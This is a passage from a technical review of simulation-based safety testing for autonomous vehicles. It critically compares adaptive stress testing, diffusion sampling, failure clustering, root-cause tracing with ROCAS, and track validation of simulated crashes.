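By the 3/n rule, 2,000 random runs without a collision suggest that the planner crashes in fewer than 0.15% of runs under this noise model. Diffusion sampling raised the rate at least twentyfold. (Its 3.1% stands for nine collisions, which is exactly 3% of 300.)

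The evaluation figures exclude training. With training included, adaptive stress testing took 14.5 hours and diffusion sampling took 16.8, both still less than the 26.2 hours for random sampling. At the study's price of $1.20 an hour, the three methods cost about $17, $20 and $31 respectively.

The comparison also leaves out the search for good settings, which took 4,500 runs across 15 combinations. Including those, adaptive stress testing used 5,800 runs, nearly three times as many as random sampling. If the true crash rate were just under 0.15%, 5,800 random runs would have produced about eight collisions. But 13 of the 15 combinations caused collisions in at least 45% of their training runs, so the method doesn't need careful tuning to find a crash.

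### Why 94.6% is not better than 3.1%

Adaptive stress testing found almost 32 times as many collisions per run, but they depended on much less likely errors. The log-likelihoods in the table differ by about 1,380, a factor of 10⁵⁹⁹ in likelihood. Part of this gap may come from run length, because each figure sums all the steps before the collision. Even so, an engineer deciding what to fix first would learn more from a crash that needs only ordinary errors.

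The failures were also very similar. Warner and colleagues warn that adaptive stress testing tends towards mode collapse, in which every failure follows the same pattern. Once the program has found a sequence that causes a failure, it gets no reward for looking for a different one.

Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, showed that a search for failures can return useless results. They simulated two cars approaching a crosswalk with two pedestrians. In all 25 failures the search returned, a pedestrian moved too close to a car that had already stopped. The researchers then added a reward for differing from earlier failures and ran the search for the same number of iterations. It again returned 25 failures, but in four a car braked too little for a pedestrian, and in six the second car followed the first too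 closely.

In a separate test, Corso and colleagues counted a collision as a success for the search only if the car had broken the rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. In most of the resulting failures, the car had behaved improperly for more than a quarter of the run. The truck study's reward includes neither addition.

Experiments on smaller problems showed that a method can produce failures in most of its runs and still miss most of the failures that can occur. Delecki and colleagues tested a simulated lunar lander and first collected 1,000 true failures, which took 2 billion random runs. They then calculated coverage, the share of these failures that had a generated failure close by. Adaptive stress testing made the lander fail in 91% of runs but covered only about 3% of the true failures. Diffusion sampling made it fail in 67% of runs and covered 88%.

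However, diffusion sampling does not guarantee variety. In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) tested a car at a crossroads with another vehicle arriving from one of four directions. When the other vehicle came from the north, a simpler sampling method caused collisions in more runs than the diffusion model (1.3% against 0.5%) but had lower coverage (48% against 90%). When it came from the west, the diffusion model's coverage was only 43%.

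Nobody can calculate coverage for the truck, because random sampling found no true failures to compare with. In the rarest case at the crossroads, Wang and colleagues needed 707 million random runs to collect about 1,000 failures. At the truck simulator's speed, that many runs would take about 1,000 years on one machine. The claim that diffusion sampling finds more varied failures in Torc's planner therefore rests on nine collisions and results from simpler systems.

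The low collision rate of diffusion sampling may also come from too little training. Delecki and colleagues used 50,000 to 100,000 runs per problem, while the truck study used 1,000. If each round only reached the closest 30% of the previous round's runs, reaching an event rarer than 0.15% would take at least six rounds, and the truck study had two. Diffusion models can sometimes progress faster because the tester can request smaller distances than those in the training data, and this one did produce collisions. It might produce many more with more rounds.

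Despite the study's title, the researchers did not weight the collisions by how likely the errors involved were, so neither percentage estimates how often the truck would crash.

### Nine collisions, five of them avoidable

Warner and colleagues sorted the nine collisions from diffusion sampling by required deceleration, the braking needed to avoid the crash. They put the truck's maximum deceleration at 7 m/s², so a truck closing at 10 m/s can avoid a collision if the gap is at least 7.1 metres.

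The researchers classed four of the nine collisions as unavoidable because the required deceleration exceeded 7 m/s². They attributed the other five, which required 7 m/s² or less, to the planner. Ten more runs were near misses, in which the time to collision (TTC) fell below 1.5 seconds without a collision.

The study gives no rule for when to stop calculating the required deceleration, which makes the split between avoidable and unavoidable collisions less clear. In a simple rear-end collision, the gap shrinks to zero while the truck is still closing in, so the required deceleration rises past any limit just before impact. The five avoidable collisions must therefore have happened differently, for example as sideswipes, or the calculation stopped before the last moment.

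Some of the four "unavoidable" collisions may also have been avoidable with earlier braking. On average, TTC fell below 1.5 seconds at 2.24 seconds before impact, but the required deceleration passed the limit only at 0.23 seconds. Full braking between those two moments could have prevented the crash, unless the other vehicle had only just entered the truck's path.

Attributing the other five to the planner is also debatable, because the planner was acting on incorrect positions. A planner could keep a larger gap when positions are uncertain, but a better perception system might prevent the same crashes. With only nine collisions, the true share of avoidable ones could be anywhere from about 21% to 86%.

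### From 300 failures to three patterns

An engineer can learn little about what went wrong from a list of several hundred error sequences. Warner and colleagues therefore used principal component analysis, which finds the main ways a set of sequences differ, to summarise 300 failures from adaptive stress testing.

Suppose three failures have sideways errors of (0, 1, 2), (0, 2, 4) and (0, 3, 6) decimetres at three moments. Their average is (0, 2, 4), and they differ from it only by multiples of (0, 1, 2). One component is therefore enough to describe the differences completely, with a value of −1, 0 or 1 for each failure. Describing real failures takes more components, each of which explains a share of the differences.

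The researchers then used k-means clustering, which groups points around common centres, and found three groups. Reversing the calculation turned each group into one typical error sequence, which Warner and colleagues call an "eigenfailure". Delecki and colleagues had done something similar with the lunar lander, whose failures fell into two groups with constant errors in opposite directions.

The largest values in the components came just before the collision, so engineers can examine those moments first. Sideways errors followed much the same pattern in every failure, while lengthwise errors varied more, and their first three components explained only 40% of the differences. The number of groups is partly the researchers' choice, since k-means requires the analyst to set it.

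Warner and colleagues conclude from the larger variation in lengthwise errors that these have more influence on whether the cut-in ends in a crash. This does not follow, because an error that every crash requires would appear in all 300 failures and vary little. They also report that a leftward error is necessary for a collision, which suggests that the consistent sideways pattern matters a great deal. Principal component analysis of failures shows how they differ, but finding their causes requires comparing them with safe runs.

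The typical sequences also contain errors that don't contribute to the crash. Adaptive stress testing often shifted the other vehicle to the right before shifting it to the left, although only the leftward shift was necessary. An engineer who took the whole sequence as a description of a sensor fault would look for the wrong fault.

Replaying the three sequences caused collisions in every scenario tested, including the original cut-in and similar ones. A fixed sequence cannot respond to the truck's movements, so this is stronger evidence of a repeatable weakness than another crash caused by the trained program. Torc could replay the same three sequences on each new release. But the study does not report how many replays it included, or whether other sequences with equally large errors would also have caused crashes. Testing such sequences would show whether the pattern of the errors matters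 or only their size.

### One cut-in and an assumed sensor

The researchers tested only one family of scenarios. They shortened and lengthened the cut-in distance by 5 metres and ran the trained stress-testing program 100 times at each new distance. All 200 runs ended in a collision, so the program did not depend on one exact distance. The results do not cover junctions, other kinds of merging or a vehicle braking ahead.

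The assumed limit on perception errors is a bigger weakness because it restricts their size but not how long they last. A badly calibrated sensor might place the other vehicle 1.5 metres too far ahead throughout a run. At 50 metres, each error would be smaller than the standard deviation of 2 metres, but the chance that 20 independent errors all place the vehicle at least 1.5 metres too far ahead is about 1 in 8 trillion. A sensor could therefore stay within the limit and still regularly produce sequences that the study treats as practically impossible.

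Lasting faults are common in practice. FleetOwner's *Torc joins Stanford to make autonomous trucks safer* mentions dirty and malfunctioning sensors and quotes Torc's Jerry Lopez, a co-author of the study, as saying that a perception system is "going to be messy".

Real systems also miss objects altogether. Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) modelled this in *PEM* by running Apollo's perception software on 1,000 recorded driving scenes and measuring how often it detected each object and how far off its position estimates were. In their model, whether the vehicle detects an object depends on where the object is, how much of it is hidden and whether the vehicle detected it a moment earlier.

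Piazzoni and colleagues then simulated Apollo with these errors as a pedestrian stepped into the road. Apollo came within 1 metre of the pedestrian in 99.2% of 500 runs with errors typical of a camera alone, but never with errors typical of lidar or of all sensors combined. The camera detected the pedestrian about as often as the other sensors, but its position errors kept Apollo from recognising the danger. This result supports Torc's focus on position errors. The study also shows that developers can take the errors from recordings, which would let a search like Torc's include missed detections and lasting faults.

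No one has yet checked the truck's simulated failures on a road or test track, and Warner and colleagues say the gap between simulation and reality remains unexplored. ACAS X had much more real-world testing before deployment. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) describes two major rounds of flight tests with scripted encounters during the development of the main version of ACAS X, and then a nine-month evaluation in flights across the United States.

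The study is also not independent of Torc, which helped fund it through Stanford's Center for AI Safety and employs three of its nine authors. Torc nevertheless lists the centre under "Independent Validation" in its account of its safety work. An outside team could repeat the search on the same planner with measured sensor errors, but it would need Torc's software.

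## Grouping failed runs and tracing them to faults

Principal component analysis reduced 300 failures of Torc's planner to three typical error sequences, but engineers still have to work out what to change in the software. Getting from a database of failed runs to an engineering change takes several steps:

1. Discard runs in which the simulator malfunctioned or another road user made the crash unavoidable.
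2. Merge runs that are nearly identical.
3. Group the rest by pattern.
4. Find the conditions, and then the part of the software, responsible for each group.
5. Change the software.
6. Rerun the failures and variations of them.
7. Check that nothing else got worse.

### From hundreds of crashes to a dozen patterns

Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026), in *Dynasto*, automated the first three steps. On a simulated two-lane motorway, a program controlled one other car and tried to make the tested vehicle crash. The researchers discarded a crash if the other car had cut in or braked too close in front, or had accelerated into the tested vehicle from behind. They calculated the smallest acceptable gap as

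safe gap = (v² − u²)/(2 × 5) + 0.2v + 5

Here v is the speed of the tested vehicle and u is the speed of the car in front. Both cars can brake at 5 m/s², the tested vehicle reacts in 0.2 seconds, and the minimum distance is 5 metres. If a car travelling at 20 m/s cuts in ahead of a tested vehicle travelling at 25 m/s, the safe gap is 32.5 metres. A crash after a cut-in at 30 metres is therefore invalid, while a crash after a cut-in at 35 metres counts against the tested vehicle.

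The short reaction time makes this a demanding standard, since a driver who takes a second to react would need another 20 metres. The filter can also discard real faults because its rules, as written, cover the whole run up to the crash. One close cut-in near the start therefore disqualifies a crash that the tested vehicle caused much later.

Humeniuk and colleagues merged duplicate failures by comparing the cars' relative positions and speeds over the last eight time steps, which left about 200 unique failures for each of the two systems they tested. They then turned each failure into a sequence of codes for events such as a cut-in by the other car, braking in the same lane, nothing notable, or the collision. The fewer codes one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one sequence into the other, the more similar the two failures are. An algorithm linked each failure to the failures most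 similar to it and looked for tightly linked groups, which gave about 12 patterns per system.

This comparison has a weakness, which a slightly altered version of the paper's own example shows.

| Failure | Sequence | Edits from the first |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-in, then braking | 0 0 0 6 0 0 7 7 999 | – |
| Same, with the cut-in one step earlier | 0 0 6 0 0 0 7 7 999 | 2 |
| Braking without a cut-in | 0 0 0 0 0 0 7 7 999 | 1 |

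The failure without a cut-in counts as the closer match. Deleting the zeros before comparing would correct this, but the comparison would then ignore timing. The number of patterns is also partly a choice, because the researchers tuned the algorithm to reproduce seven groups they had made by hand.

As with grouping by impact angle, two crashes in the same group can still have different causes.

### A readable rule for when the vehicle fails

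A decision tree can find the conditions that failures share. It tries many ways of splitting the runs in two, such as speeds above and below 14 m/s, and keeps the split that best separates failures from passes. It then splits each part in the same way.

In an invented example, engineers run 1,000 simulations of a pedestrian stepping into the road, varying speeds and the number of cyclists, and 100 fail.

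| | 0 or 1 cyclist | 2 or 3 cyclists |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 14 m/s | 6 of 375 runs fail | 10 of 375 runs fail |
| Above 14 m/s | 4 of 125 runs fail | 80 of 125 runs fail |

How mixed a group of runs is can be measured in several ways, often as 2p(1 − p), where p is the share that failed. For all 1,000 runs, this value is 0.18. Splitting by speed lowers the weighted average across the two resulting groups to 0.143, while splitting by cyclists lowers it only to 0.167, so the tree splits by speed first. It then splits the fast runs by the number of cyclists. This gives engineers a readable rule that predicts failure when the vehicle's speed exceeds 14 m/s and two or more cyclists are present. The rule covers 80 of the 100 failures, and 64% of the runs that match it failed. The other 20 failures may have a different cause.

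Crespo-Rodriguez, Birchler and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics*, trained decision trees and other models on 6,122 simulated runs in which a lane-keeping system drove along a computer-generated road with no other traffic. The car left its lane in half the runs. They started with 200 features and used instance space analysis, which selects the features most closely related to the outcome and places the runs on a two-dimensional map where failures and passes separate.

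The analysis kept ten features. Five describe the road: its length, its largest and smallest bend angles, how much the angles vary, and the area its curves cover. The other five describe the drive: three measures of steering, the car's highest altitude, and how active its stability control was. Failures were most common on roads with a long straight stretch followed by a sharp bend.

The table shows how well two of the models predicted failures in runs they were not trained on. Precision is the share of predicted failures that were real, and recall is the share of real failures that the model predicted.

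| Features used | Decision tree: precision, recall | Random forest (many trees combined): precision, recall |
|---|---|---|
| Road only | 86%, 84% | 91%, 87% |
| Drive only | 72%, 66% | 76%, 81% |
| Both | 90%, 90% | 96%, 92% |

Only the model that uses road features alone can help testers choose runs without simulating them. Crespo-Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the combined features can do this too, but those features include how hard the car steers, which testers can't know for a new road until the car has driven it.

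The study does not report how many runs would be saved, but its figures allow an estimate. The full collection contains just over 32,000 roads, and the car left its lane on about 3,060 of them. If the random forest made errors at the same rates across the whole collection, a tester would run about 5,100 roads, skip the other 84%, and find 87% of the failures, missing about 400. The tester would also have to simulate several thousand roads to train the model before saving any runs. A new software release may fail on different roads, and a model trained on the old release could skip the runs that would reveal the new failures.

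### Why a correlated feature need not be the cause

Road length had the strongest correlation with failure (−0.71), with runs on shorter roads failing more often. Suppose a car leaves its lane at a sharp bend. If the road were extended by 200 metres after that bend, the car would still leave its lane at the same place. Length can't have caused this failure, and runs on short roads probably failed more often because of how the bends were arranged. The steering features are hard to interpret for a different reason. A car steers hard when it is about to leave its lane, so hard steering may be a result of the failure.

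The cyclists in the invented example could mislead engineers in a similar way. If the runs came from recorded traffic, most scenes with several cyclists might be from the evening rush hour, when low sun dazzles the camera. The tree could then split on the number of cyclists even though the sun caused the failures. A sweep that draws each parameter independently avoids most such correlations, but a search for crashes can create new ones because it keeps reusing the same dangerous combinations.

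A controlled rerun changes one condition and keeps the rest the same. The engineer reruns the 80 failures without the cyclists but with the same low sun, then with the cyclists under an overcast sky. If the vehicle still crashes without the cyclists but stops crashing under the overcast sky, the sun is the better explanation. If each change prevents the crash on its own, the failure needs both conditions. The engineer should also rerun the unchanged scenarios several times, since some crashes disappear by chance. In the changed runs, the engineer should check that the vehicle reached the pedestrian at about the same time and speed as before.

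### One accident traced through ROCAS

*ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024) automates controlled reruns of simulated accidents. It changes the traffic scene until the accident no longer happens, then restores the scene and changes the software's settings instead. (This Feng is not the author of the Michigan study.)

In one of their accidents, Baidu's Apollo 7.0 drives straight across a junction in the rain while a large truck turns left. The truck skids, and Apollo fails to give way and hits it. The investigation goes as follows:

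1. **Replay the accident.** ROCAS rebuilds the scene in the simulator from the recorded positions of the road users.
2. **Change the scene.** A genetic algorithm looks for the smallest change that prevents the accident. It can alter other road users, traffic lights, buildings and the weather, and it favours objects close to and in front of the car. It also has to keep everyone's movements similar, because otherwise it could simply stop all the traffic. Turning the truck from 310 to 300 degrees prevents the collision.
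3. **Find the module.** ROCAS compares the messages that Apollo's modules exchanged in the crash with those in the safe run. It works backwards from the control module to find where the messages first diverged, and arrives at the planning module.
4. **Change the settings.** ROCAS restores the truck's original angle and searches the planning module's settings. Apollo has to drive almost as before until shortly before the crash, so a setting that keeps it parked doesn't count. Raising a safety buffer from 0.1 to 1 prevents the collision. Apollo adds this buffer when it checks whether an obstacle overlaps its path.
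5. **Read the code.** The researchers looked up where Apollo uses the buffer and found the real fault nearby. Apollo assumed that the truck was facing along its path of travel. The truck was skidding, so its real outline blocked Apollo's path while the outline in the software did not.

With its original code, Apollo hit the truck at 10 km/h. When the researchers made it use the truck's real angle, it stopped and waited. A larger buffer only hides the fault, and Feng and colleagues warn that it could make Apollo stop for vehicles that are safely out of the way.

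Another accident shows the timing in step 3 more clearly. Apollo misclassified a slowly moving car as a stationary object. The control messages diverged after 7.1 seconds, the planning messages after 7.0 and the prediction messages after 4.5, so ROCAS traced the accident to the prediction module. It excluded the vehicle's status messages, which had diverged after 1.5 seconds, because it links two modules only if their messages diverge within three seconds of each other.

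A setting's name can also suggest changing its value in the wrong direction. In a third accident, Apollo hit a car that was turning left into its lane. Apollo's "yield distance" was 5. Raising it to 10 did not help, but lowering it to 2 prevented the crash. Apollo uses this distance to decide where to stop. A large value put the stopping point so close to Apollo that it could not stop in time, so it did not yield.

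### How often ROCAS worked, and at what cost

Feng and colleagues started with 184 accidents and other failures that earlier testing tools had found. They removed minor cases and those that nobody could provoke from outside the car, which left 144 accidents of 12 types, seven from Apollo and five from LAV, a research system. ROCAS identified the object that triggered the accident for all 12 types and a responsible setting for ten. Results by type are more informative than a count of accidents because three types account for 116 of the 144.

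Neither of the two unsolved types of failure was caused by a setting. In one, other vehicles hit Apollo from the side or from behind while it stood still. In the other, LAV had no drivable route to its destination and left the road.

Even for the ten solved types, a setting that prevents the accident may be a bad repair. LAV brakes when its estimated probability that it should brake is above 10%. In one accident, it stopped suddenly because it reacted to the wrong traffic light, and ROCAS prevented this by raising the threshold to 90%. A car with that setting might drive through a red light that does apply to it unless its estimate is above 90%.

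The researchers tested the new settings on 200 slightly altered versions of the original runs, and every new setting completed more of them than the old one. This is weak evidence that nothing else got worse, because the altered runs stay close to the original accidents and a higher success rate can hide new failures. If a change fixes 30 runs and breaks 10 others, the number of completed runs rises by 20, but an engineer still needs to know which 10 broke.

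Searching through the settings took 76% of the computing time, changing the scene took 16%, and comparing messages took 7%. Apollo has 1,114 settings, and the researchers found no responsible setting within 12 hours when they didn't narrow the search to one module. They report that choosing a module removes 85.8% of the settings on average, but this average weights Apollo's four main modules equally. ROCAS traced five of the six Apollo types it solved to the planning module, which has 222 settings, so the usual reduction was about 80%.

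ROCAS requires access to the messages between modules. In an end-to-end system, it can identify the object that triggered an accident, but not a module or a setting.

### Variations that no longer test the fault

Software may pass the original scenario only because engineers have tuned it to that scenario, so they also run variations. In *Bug2Scenario*, Cao, Mao and colleagues (2026) examined how many variations still test the original fault, starting with 30 failures of Autoware. Language models proposed changes to the weather, the route or the other road users, and a program turned each proposal into a scenario. Two reviewers then judged from videos and recorded data whether the original failure mechanism had recurred.

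The software had not changed, so a perfect set of variations would have failed every time. Of 180 variations, 94 ended in a collision or another violation. Only 65 of the 180 clearly repeated the original mechanism, another 34 did so partly, and 81 did not. Collisions were the hardest failures to preserve, and only 11% of their variations clearly repeated the mechanism.

The method's advantage over a simpler one, which gives the language models only a summary of the scenario and the type of failure, is uncertain. The simpler method produced 53 variations out of 180 that clearly repeated the mechanism, compared with 65 for the full method, and the difference could be chance (p = 0.104). In one case, the simpler method turned a collision with another road user into a red-light violation.

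A further 78 of the 180 runs showed no violation or were incomplete. If engineers had run these variations only after a repair, they could have mistaken many of the results for proof that the repair worked. They should run each variation on the old software first and keep only those that fail there because of the fault being repaired.

A test that once detected a fault can also stop detecting it, as in the earlier example of two cars at a crossroads. Suppose a later release of Apollo approaches junctions more slowly and arrives after the skidding truck has gone. The test would then pass even if someone accidentally restored the code that gets the truck's angle wrong.

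A validity criterion can catch this by requiring that the truck block Apollo's path while Apollo approaches. Engineers can also occasionally put the old fault back into a copy of the new release. If the test still passes, it no longer detects the fault, and the truck needs a new starting time.

### Searching for what a new version does worse

Rerunning saved tests can't reveal a new fault in a situation that no saved test covers. In *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach*, Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues (2025) presented CoCoMagic, a method that searches for scenarios where two versions of a system behave differently. They compared the original InterFuser, one of the end-to-end autopilots from the CCTest study, with a version they had retrained on additional data.

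It is often hard to define the right behaviour for a complicated traffic scene. CoCoMagic avoids this by running each scene twice, once as it is and once with a change that should make the vehicle slow down, such as rain, nightfall or a pedestrian ahead. The violation score E measures how far the vehicle falls short of the expected slowdown. CoCoMagic searches for large values of

difference = |max(E_new, 0) − max(E_old, 0)|

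In one example, the change added rain and a pedestrian on a crossing. The old version stopped, so its violation counted as 0. The new version drove past the pedestrian at close range and scored 1.14, a difference of 1.14. But slowing down is only a stand-in for safety, because a version that already drove slowly in the original scene could score badly for not slowing further.

CoCoMagic evolves one population of scenes and another of changes, and keeps the scenes and changes that work best in combination. Yousefizadeh and colleagues compared it with an ordinary genetic algorithm and random search, running each method ten times with 500 simulated scenarios per search.

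| | CoCoMagic | Genetic algorithm | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference between versions | 1.55 | 1.01 | 1.11 |
| Average duration of a search | 7.4 hours | 9.0 hours | 8.9 hours |

With moderate requirements for severity and variety, CoCoMagic found nearly twice as many distinct cases as either alternative. The genetic algorithm found more than CoCoMagic when the researchers counted only very dissimilar cases and accepted milder differences.

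Keeping the scenes realistic made severe cases harder to find. The researchers collected about 800 scenes from earlier InterFuser drives, started the search from them and penalised scenes that differed too much from them. The resulting scenes were 47% closer to the collected ones, but the search found 34% fewer distinct cases and the average difference fell by 35%. The earlier drives took place in the same simulator, so the scenes were realistic only relative to simulated driving.

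Some differences between versions were only noise. To filter these out, CoCoMagic simulated promising cases twice more and took the median of the three results, which removed 53 of 412 alarms. Some noise can still pass this check. For example, a violation that occurs in half of all runs and appeared in the first has a 75% chance of recurring in at least one of the next two, which is enough to pass.

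The researchers trained RuleFit on 2,573 cases to explain the remaining differences. RuleFit turns the branches of many decision trees into rules and keeps the most useful ones. One rule was that the new version did worse when it was moving slowly and a pedestrian on the left was extremely close. Another was that it did better when it was moving slowly in very dark conditions.

RuleFit produced about 29 rules with two conditions each. Its average prediction error was 0.71, compared with 0.68 for a random forest with about 1,000 much longer rules. RuleFit's rules were therefore easier to read and only slightly less accurate, but none of the models predicted the size of a difference well.

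Four industry experts gave the ten most important rules an average of 4.0 out of 5 for being easy to understand and 3.8 for helping them decide what to test. Practitioners at the car manufacturer in Song and colleagues' review thought CoCoMagic could support regression testing between versions. But the experts did not judge whether the rules identify causes, and Yousefizadeh and colleagues describe the rules as starting points for further investigation. To check the rule about the pedestrian on the left, an engineer could move the pedestrian further away, leave everything else unchanged and run both versions again.

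## Checking simulated failures in other simulators and on a test track

A repair based on a simulated crash is useful only if the crash could also happen outside that simulator. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) surveys 235 studies of the differences between simulation and reality and describes two ways a simulator can mislead testers.

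A false alarm is a failure that occurs in the simulator but not in reality. Engineers waste time tracing its cause in the software, and their fix may make the vehicle worse, for example by making it brake for a hazard that exists only in the simulator. But investigating the failure also gives them a chance to notice the simulator's error.

A missed failure is a run that the vehicle passes in the simulator but would fail on the road. Engineers rarely investigate passes, so they are unlikely to find missed failures, which also lower the estimated crash rate.

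Repeating simulated failures on a track can show which ones are false alarms. Finding failures that did not appear in simulation requires repeating simulated passes too, which takes many more track tests because most sweeps produce far more passes than failures.

### A hesitating pedestrian, written in Scenic

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) made both checks with a real car, a Lincoln MKZ. It ran Apollo 3.5, the version in which AV-Fuzzer had found its crashes. They used GoMentum Station, a test site in California, and built a copy of its streets for the LGSVL simulator from lidar scans and photographs. Waymo later made both checks with a real car for some of its own simulated tests.

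In the scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses, stops partway and then walks on. The team described it in Scenic, a programming language for traffic scenes. A Scenic program places each road user, gives it a behaviour, and can contain ranges instead of fixed numbers. It therefore defines a logical scenario and also how likely each concrete scenario is. This program fixed the starting positions and a walking speed of 1 m/s, and drew three parameters uniformly:

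- the delay between the car moving off and the pedestrian starting to walk (7 to 15 seconds)
- the distance the pedestrian walks before stopping (4 to 7 metres)
- the length of the hesitation (1 to 3 seconds).

A toolkit called VerifAI drew the values, started the simulations and recorded the safety margin of each run. A run counted as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the centre of the pedestrian. Of 1,294 runs, about 26 (2%) were unsafe.

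Because there were only three parameters, the team could plot the margins and pick track tests by eye. They chose two unsafe cases from the main cluster of failures, three "marginal" cases that passed but lay close to failures, and two safe cases surrounded by other passes. They left out a second group of failures that had long delays because the track equipment could not easily reproduce them.

On the track, a motorised pulley system moved a dummy across the road. The team wanted the dummy to start when the car reached a set distance, but the equipment did not support this, so someone triggered it by hand after a countdown. At 5 m/s, a half-second timing error would put the car 2.5 metres from its intended position when the dummy started, a distance equal to the safety threshold. Setting up took about eight people half a day, and the runs took another half day.

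### What happened in 23 track runs

| Case | Delay | Walk | Hesitation | Smallest distance in simulation | Smallest distance in each track run | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe 1 | 10.5 s | 4.5 m | 2.7 s | 2.23 m | 2.06, 2.24, 4.02, 6.19 m | 2 of 4 |
| Unsafe 2 | 11.5 s | 4.2 m | 2.9 s | 1.91 m | 2.44, 3.24, 1.58, 2.24 m | 3 of 4 |
| Marginal 1 | 8.5 s | 4.2 m | 2.1 s | 4.05 m | 7.20, 7.89 m | 0 of 2 |
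| Marginal 2 | 8.8 s | 5.0 m | 2.0 s | 4.78 m | 3.40, 8.01, 14.38, 8.05, 8.48 m | 0 of 5 |
| Marginal 3 | 10.0 s | 4.9 m | 1.0 s | 5.85 m | 1.94, 6.36, 5.73 m | 1 of 3 |
| Safe 1 | 7.6 s | 6.9 m | 2.9 s | 5.45 m | 2.79, 8.50, 7.85 m | 0 of 3 |
| Safe 2 | 8.4 s | 6.3 m | 2.5 s | 5.95 m | 6.36, 9.00 m | 0 of 2 |

The cases that failed in simulation failed in 5 of 8 track runs (62.5%), and the car hit the dummy in one of these. The cases that passed in simulation passed in 14 of 15 track runs (93.3%). The one failure was in a marginal case whose simulated distance, 5.85 metres, was larger than that of one of the "safe" cases. In this case, closeness to known failures predicted the track failure better than the simulated distance did.

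The 2.5-metre threshold is a crude measure of danger. In the closest run, at 1.58 metres, the car did not hit the dummy. The front bumper is 2.1 metres from the car's centre, so the dummy must have been beside the car. Another run was below the threshold by only 6 centimetres, so a threshold of 2.4 metres would have reduced the confirmed failures from five to four.

### How little the track sample can settle

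If the 23 runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be 24% to 91% for the share of predicted failures that prove correct and 68% to 99.8% for the share of predicted passes that do.

But the runs were repeats of only seven cases. Three of the seven had at least one unsafe track run, and these three included both cases that the simulator had predicted would fail. If the predictions were no better than random guesses, both cases would still be among those three one time in seven.

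Measuring the share of confirmed failures to within 10 percentage points would take about 90 different simulated failures, more than three times as many as the sweep found. At 10 to 15 minutes a run, testing them would take 15 to 22 hours on the track, plus set-up time.

Even with the 93.3% figure, the simulator could have missed many failures, because nearly all the simulated runs were passes. If 1 in 15 of the roughly 1,268 passes would fail on the track, the simulator missed about 85 failures, while only about 16 of the 26 failures it found would be real. The true number of missed failures is probably lower, because 10 of the 15 track runs came from marginal cases. The two safe cases had no failures in five runs, but that result is compatible with any failure rate up to 45%.

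### Why the track runs differed from the simulation

Fremont and colleagues list four possible causes of the mismatch:

- The starting conditions differed, for example because of GPS errors.
- The simulator did not model the movement of the car accurately, and the hand-operated trigger was imprecise.
- The sensor data differed, with fewer lidar points in simulation.
- Apollo ran on different computers, which changed its timing.

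To separate the trigger errors from other errors, the team simulated four track runs five times each, using the actual delays and movements from the track. They compared the trajectories using the Skorokhod metric, which measures the largest difference in position or time after aligning two trajectories. Even with the pedestrian's timing corrected, the track and simulated trajectories differed by 5 to 11 metres or seconds, while repeated simulations differed from each other by only 1 to 4. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not properly model a slight uphill slope.

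The team also replayed the data from the six unsafe track runs to find out what had gone wrong. In the collision, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In four other runs, its planner switched back and forth between yielding and going first. In the sixth, Apollo predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car.

The two unsafe runs of the first case had different causes, one in perception and the other in planning. Both count as confirming the same simulated failure, but repairing only the planner would not have removed the cause of the collision. Comparing the causes of failures, as well as whether each run was unsafe, would test the simulator more strictly.

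### Which parts of a test need to be real

A team can also mix real and simulated parts. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, compared four arrangements using a small-scale car on indoor tracks:

| Arrangement | Car's movement | Camera and lidar data |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | simulated | simulated |
| Vehicle in the loop | real | simulated |
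| Mixed reality | real | real, with virtual objects added |
| Physical test | real | real |

Mixed reality lets testers place a virtual obstacle in front of a real car. The software draws the obstacle over the live camera image. At each lidar point, it keeps the shorter of the real and virtual distances, so the virtual obstacle hides whatever is behind it.

The researchers tested an end-to-end driving system and a modular one on two tracks in three scenarios, each with two obstacles. Differences in sensor data changed the car's behaviour more than differences in how it moved. Of the three setups that used simulation, mixed reality came closest to reproducing the failures of the physical tests. These results suggest that putting a real car on a track adds limited realism if its software still receives simulated sensor data. The Michigan team's Lincoln, for example, received the positions of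 virtual cars by radio.

The small car's lidar had a range of only 5 metres, and the tests covered lane keeping and stationary obstacles. Differences in braking and tyre grip may matter much more for a full-size car at motorway speed.

Generative models can also make simulated camera images look more like real ones, but a more realistic image does not necessarily lead to the same test result as a real one. Only 61 of the 235 studies in the 2026 survey measured more than one kind of difference between simulation and reality, such as both sensor data and driving behaviour. A manufacturer that has to show regulators its simulation is credible would need to compare simulated test results with real ones.

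### When a costly simulation is worth running

There is too little track time to test thousands of cases, so testers often use a detailed simulator to check a simpler one. *SimFusion* selects one of the two before each run. The simpler simulators in the study gave the driving software the true positions of other road users and simplified vehicle movement, which made them 1.8 to 4 times as fast as the detailed ones.

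The method first simulates a set of scenarios in both simulators and trains a classifier to predict from the parameters whether the two will agree on pass or fail. During the search, it follows a simple rule:

- If the predicted probability of agreement is above 0.8, run the scenario in the cheap simulator.
- Otherwise, run it in the costly one.

The researchers chose 0.8 using the Youden index, which gives equal weight to the classifier's error rates on agreements and on disagreements. But they consider missed failures worse than false alarms, which is a reason to set the threshold higher.

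The simulators gave the same pass-or-fail result in 78.5% of scenarios for Autoware Mini, a small version of the Autoware driving software, and 62.3% for a motion planner called FrenetiX. Almost all of this agreement was on passes, so these figures overstate how good the lightweight simulators were. Scenarios that failed in one simulator also failed in the other only 6.5% to 25.4% of the time. Labeling every scenario a pass would have matched the compute-heavy simulator's results more often than the lightweight simulator did.

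The paper states that the simulators requiring less computation erred mostly by missing failures, but its precision and recall figures imply that false alarms were more common.

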